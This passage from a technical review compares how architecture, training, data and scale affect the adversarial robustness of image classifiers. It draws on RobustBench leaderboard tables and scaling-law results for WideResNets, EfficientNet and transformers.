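Differences in training could explain much of the pattern. Devaguptapu and colleagues used published weights or trained each network until it matched its published accuracy, so training procedures varied between networks. Across the five hand-made and five searched networks on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD have a correlation of −0.94. Given their clean accuracies, a straight line fitted to these ten networks predicts 16.8% under PGD for the random cells and 25.8% for the ensembles, and both scored lower. The line mostly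 connects two clusters, so it can't show whether training or architecture separates them, but the random cells have no clear advantage once clean accuracy is taken into account.

### Size and the EfficientNet exception

Devaguptapu and colleagues also compared networks of different sizes within five families on ImageNet. In four families, the largest network was the most robust under PGD. The fifth, EfficientNet, consists of a network found by architecture search and larger versions that increase its depth, width and input image size together. Accuracy under PGD in this family rose from 8.11% at 5.3 million parameters to 16.99% at 19.3 million, then fell to 11.20% at 66.4 million.

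They infer that adding parameters stops helping at around 20 to 25 million. But they gave every EfficientNet images of 224 by 224 pixels, and the larger versions were designed for larger images. The three largest versions also have lower clean accuracy than the 19-million-parameter version, so the mismatch in image size may explain the decline.

EfficientNet also complicates the comparison of searched and hand-made networks. Its best version reaches 16.99% on ImageNet, 6.5 points above DenseNet-169, the most robust hand-made network, but the main comparison excludes EfficientNet. Devaguptapu and colleagues suggest that the coordinated scaling of depth and width makes it robust. If so, the robustness would again come from the outer structure.

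### The RobustBench standings

Comparisons of adversarially trained networks can draw on the much larger collection in *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues. It accepts only defences that have generally non-zero gradients, produce non-random output and run no optimisation when classifying an image. It ranks each network by its accuracy under the most damaging known attack, usually AutoAttack.

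The leaderboards have changed little recently. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 defended networks for CIFAR-10 and 30 for ImageNet in July 2026, and the newest dated from 2024. The table shows leading entries from RobustBench's collection of downloadable networks, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Rank | Architecture | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
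|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | WRN-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | WRN-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | WRN-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| ImageNet | 1 | Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet | 5 | ConvNeXt-L | 78.02% | 58.48% |
| ImageNet | 17 | RaWideResNet-101-2 | 73.44% | 48.94% |

The top 21 models on CIFAR-10 are all WideResNets, modified WideResNets, or combinations that include one. The leader has roughly 365 million parameters, about a hundred times as many as a typical DARTS network, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks it first. On ImageNet, the top 16 models are transformers and ConvNeXts. The best older-style residual network is Peng and colleagues' RaWideResNet, in 17th place.

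Neither list includes a network built from a searched cell, and neither does a 95-entry copy of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard from 2024 in *Initial Query*, a page on the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini's website. The networks from controlled experiments do appear. Besides the RaWideResNets, the CIFAR-10 list includes a RobustResNet in fourteenth place and WRN-34-R in twenty-fourth.

Most of the leading CIFAR-10 networks were trained on far more than the dataset's 50,000 training images. The notes in *Initial Query* list 50 million generated images for WRN-70-16 and its Ra version, and 20 million for the two best WRN-28-10 networks. RobustBench doesn't count generated images as extra data, so Bunzel's figure of 26.5% of CIFAR-10 networks with extra data understates how common additional images are. On ImageNet, he found that only one of 30 networks used extra data.

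Even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. MeanSparse, which modifies a network after training, reaches 75.28% with WRN-94-16 under AutoAttack, and Bunzel calls it the most robust network on CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues list it at 73.10%, below the ordinary WRN-94-16. On ImageNet, its score with Swin-L drops from 62.12% to 58.92%, and it loses first place there too. Differences of a point or two between the top networks can therefore depend on whether anyone has designed an attack for a particular network.

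All of these networks lose clean accuracy in exchange for robustness. Bunzel compared 41 of the CIFAR-10 networks with the published accuracy of the same architectures after standard training, and found that the robust versions were 7.9 points less accurate on average.

### Gains from scale and data

The leading CIFAR-10 network came from a study of how robustness grows with computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, adversarially trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images. They used seven sets of generated images, whose quality they measured by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images. They then fitted this formula to the loss on attacked test images:

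L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first term is the loss that a larger network would remove, and the second is the loss that more images would remove. E′ is the loss that remains however large N and D become. Better images can change B′ and E′.

In a related fit, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how best to divide additional computation between network size (N) and dataset size (D). With one of their best image generators, the ideal N grew as computation to the power 0.56, and the ideal D as computation to the power 0.43. The best use of ten times the computation is therefore a network about 3.6 times as large and a dataset about 2.7 times as large. With the worst images, the factors were 5.4 and 1.9, because adding poor images helps less.

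These estimates showed that earlier record-holders had divided their computation badly. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous record with 20% less computation to train and 70% less to classify images. With the same training computation as the previous record-holder, a network one third the size scored about one point higher. Their largest run used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and raised the record by about three points.

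The formula also predicts that accuracy will level off near 90%. People in a small test also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer matched their original labels. Even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, reaching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, up to a billion times as many as the record run. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that meaningful progress requires more efficient training algorithms and better architectures.

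*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a later comparison of many kinds of finished networks, reports that networks of similar size had similar robustness despite different training objectives. According to the abstract, a tenfold increase in model size lowered the attacks' success rate by about 13.4 points on average, and a tenfold increase in training data lowered it by about 3.2. The attacks included random perturbations, masks and image corruptions rather than PGD or AutoAttack, so these figures don't apply to the RobustBench results. The abstract also describes data quality, architecture and training objectives as more decisive than scale alone.

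### The case for scale and training

Some RobustBench entries differ mainly in one respect, so they can be compared roughly. The accuracies in this table come from Croce and colleagues, except the 2018 figure, which comes from *Initial Query*.

| Difference | Shared features | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods of 2018 and 2022 | WRN-34-10, CIFAR-10, no extra images | 44.04% and 58.04% |
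| Without and with extra images | WRN-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 57.14% and 65.87% |
| WRN-28-10 and WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-10, a million generated images | 60.73% and 64.20% |
| WRN-70-16 and RaWideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10, 50 million generated images | 70.69% and 71.07% |
| Two training procedures | Swin-B, ImageNet | 38.30% and 56.16% |
| ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L | ImageNet, same research group | 58.48% and 59.56% |

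Changing the training or data while keeping the architecture adds 9 to 18 points of robust accuracy. Using the larger WideResNet adds 3.5 points. Choosing a better block and stage depths, or a transformer instead of a ConvNeXt, adds about one point or less. WRN-28-10 appears fifteen times with adversarial training on the CIFAR-10 list, with robust accuracies from 54.92% to 67.73%. That range is almost 13 points, while published cells under the same training differ by only a few points.

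The history of the record supports the same view. Between 2018 and 2024, the record robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44.04% to 73.71%, and the first and last networks are both WideResNets, a design from 2016. Bartoldson and colleagues report that their formula, which has no term for architecture, accurately predicts the robustness of configurations they had not used to fit it. On this view, a researcher with computation to spare should put it into more data, better training and a larger standard network rather than an architecture search, which would gain a percentage point that the next improvement in training could make irrelevant.

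### Why leaderboards can't settle the matter

WideResNets receive the best training partly because they are so widely used. Bartoldson and colleagues chose the ordinary WideResNet for this reason, although they note that the modified version by Peng and colleagues had scored higher. No entry on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard shows what a searched cell would achieve with 365 million parameters and 300 million generated images, so the absence of searched cells from the lists is not evidence that they would do badly.

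The division between scale and architecture also depends partly on how the terms are defined. WRN-70-16 differs from WRN-28-10 only in depth and width, which are part of the outer structure. A search over the outer structure could choose between them, and the difference would then count as a gain from architecture.

Comparing two good designs also understates how much architecture can matter. In *EasyRobust*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained many networks on ImageNet, using one basic procedure for all the convolutional ones. The convolutional networks' accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 ranged from 23.08% for VGG-13 to 41.72% for EfficientNet-B3. EfficientNet-B0 scored 35.06% and ResNet-50 34.90%, though EfficientNet-B0 has only about a fifth as many parameters. Its clean accuracy was 3.3 points lower. Because EfficientNet originated in architecture search, this is the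 best sign in these comparisons that search can help at a given size, but EfficientNet doesn't use a repeated DARTS cell.

Mao and colleagues also found that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks. ViT-S/16, a transformer similar in size to ResNet-50, reached 39.20% robust accuracy. But they trained the transformers for 300 passes and the convolutional networks for 90, with different optimisers and image alterations, so this difference can't be attributed to architecture. Among the convolutional networks, which were all trained the same way, adding squeeze-and-excitation lowered the robust accuracy of ResNet-50 by 1.3 points and of ResNet-101 by 3.9. This agrees with Huang, Lu and colleagues, who found that the standard module reduced robustness, but not with Peng and colleagues.

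### The value of a small gain at a fixed budget

On a phone or in a small laboratory, it isn't feasible to make up for a weaker architecture by using a network ten times as large. In these settings, a better measure of an architectural gain is how much larger an ordinary network would have to be to reach the same accuracy.

On the leaderboard, with a million generated images, going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 multiplies the parameters by about 7.3 and adds 3.47 points, or about 4 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, the 0.38 points that separate the RaWideResNet from WRN-70-16 are roughly equivalent to 24% more parameters. The equivalent may be larger among very large networks, where size helps less. In the same series, going from WRN-70-16 to WRN-106-16 also added 0.38 points but took about 55% more parameters. However, 0.38 points is only 38 test images, and each figure comes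 from a single network, so the RaWideResNet's gain could be due to chance.

At 4 points per tenfold increase in parameters, the 2.8-point lead of the smallest RobustResNet over WRN-28-10 would be equivalent to about five times as many parameters. Architectural changes to small networks can bring gains of this size or more. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that an added module raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by 4.99 points against a combination of attacks, with a modest loss of clean accuracy. Changes to training can bring similar gains in networks of this size. Ye and colleagues gained 4.8 points under PGD-20 with smoothing and gradual growth, and ended with an ordinary ResNet-18.

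The scaling formula suggests how both sides could be right. Suppose a better architecture lowers A to A′ and leaves the other constants unchanged. Its advantage in loss is then

(A − A′)/N^α

which shrinks as the network grows. But the better architecture reaches the same loss as an ordinary network of size N with only

N′ = N · (A′/A)^(1/α)

parameters, which is the same proportional saving at every size. If α were 0.5 and A′ were 10% below A, the better network would need 19% fewer parameters whether N was one million or a hundred million. Its advantage in loss, however, would be ten times smaller at the larger size. A leaderboard dominated by huge networks would then show almost no effect of architecture, even though the better design saved a fifth of the parameters throughout.

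An architecture could instead change α, which would make the saving grow or shrink with size, or lower E′ and so raise the eventual limit. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula only to WideResNets, so their results can't distinguish these cases. Fitting it separately to WideResNets, RobustResNets and networks of searched cells, all trained on the same generated images, would show which constants the architecture affects.
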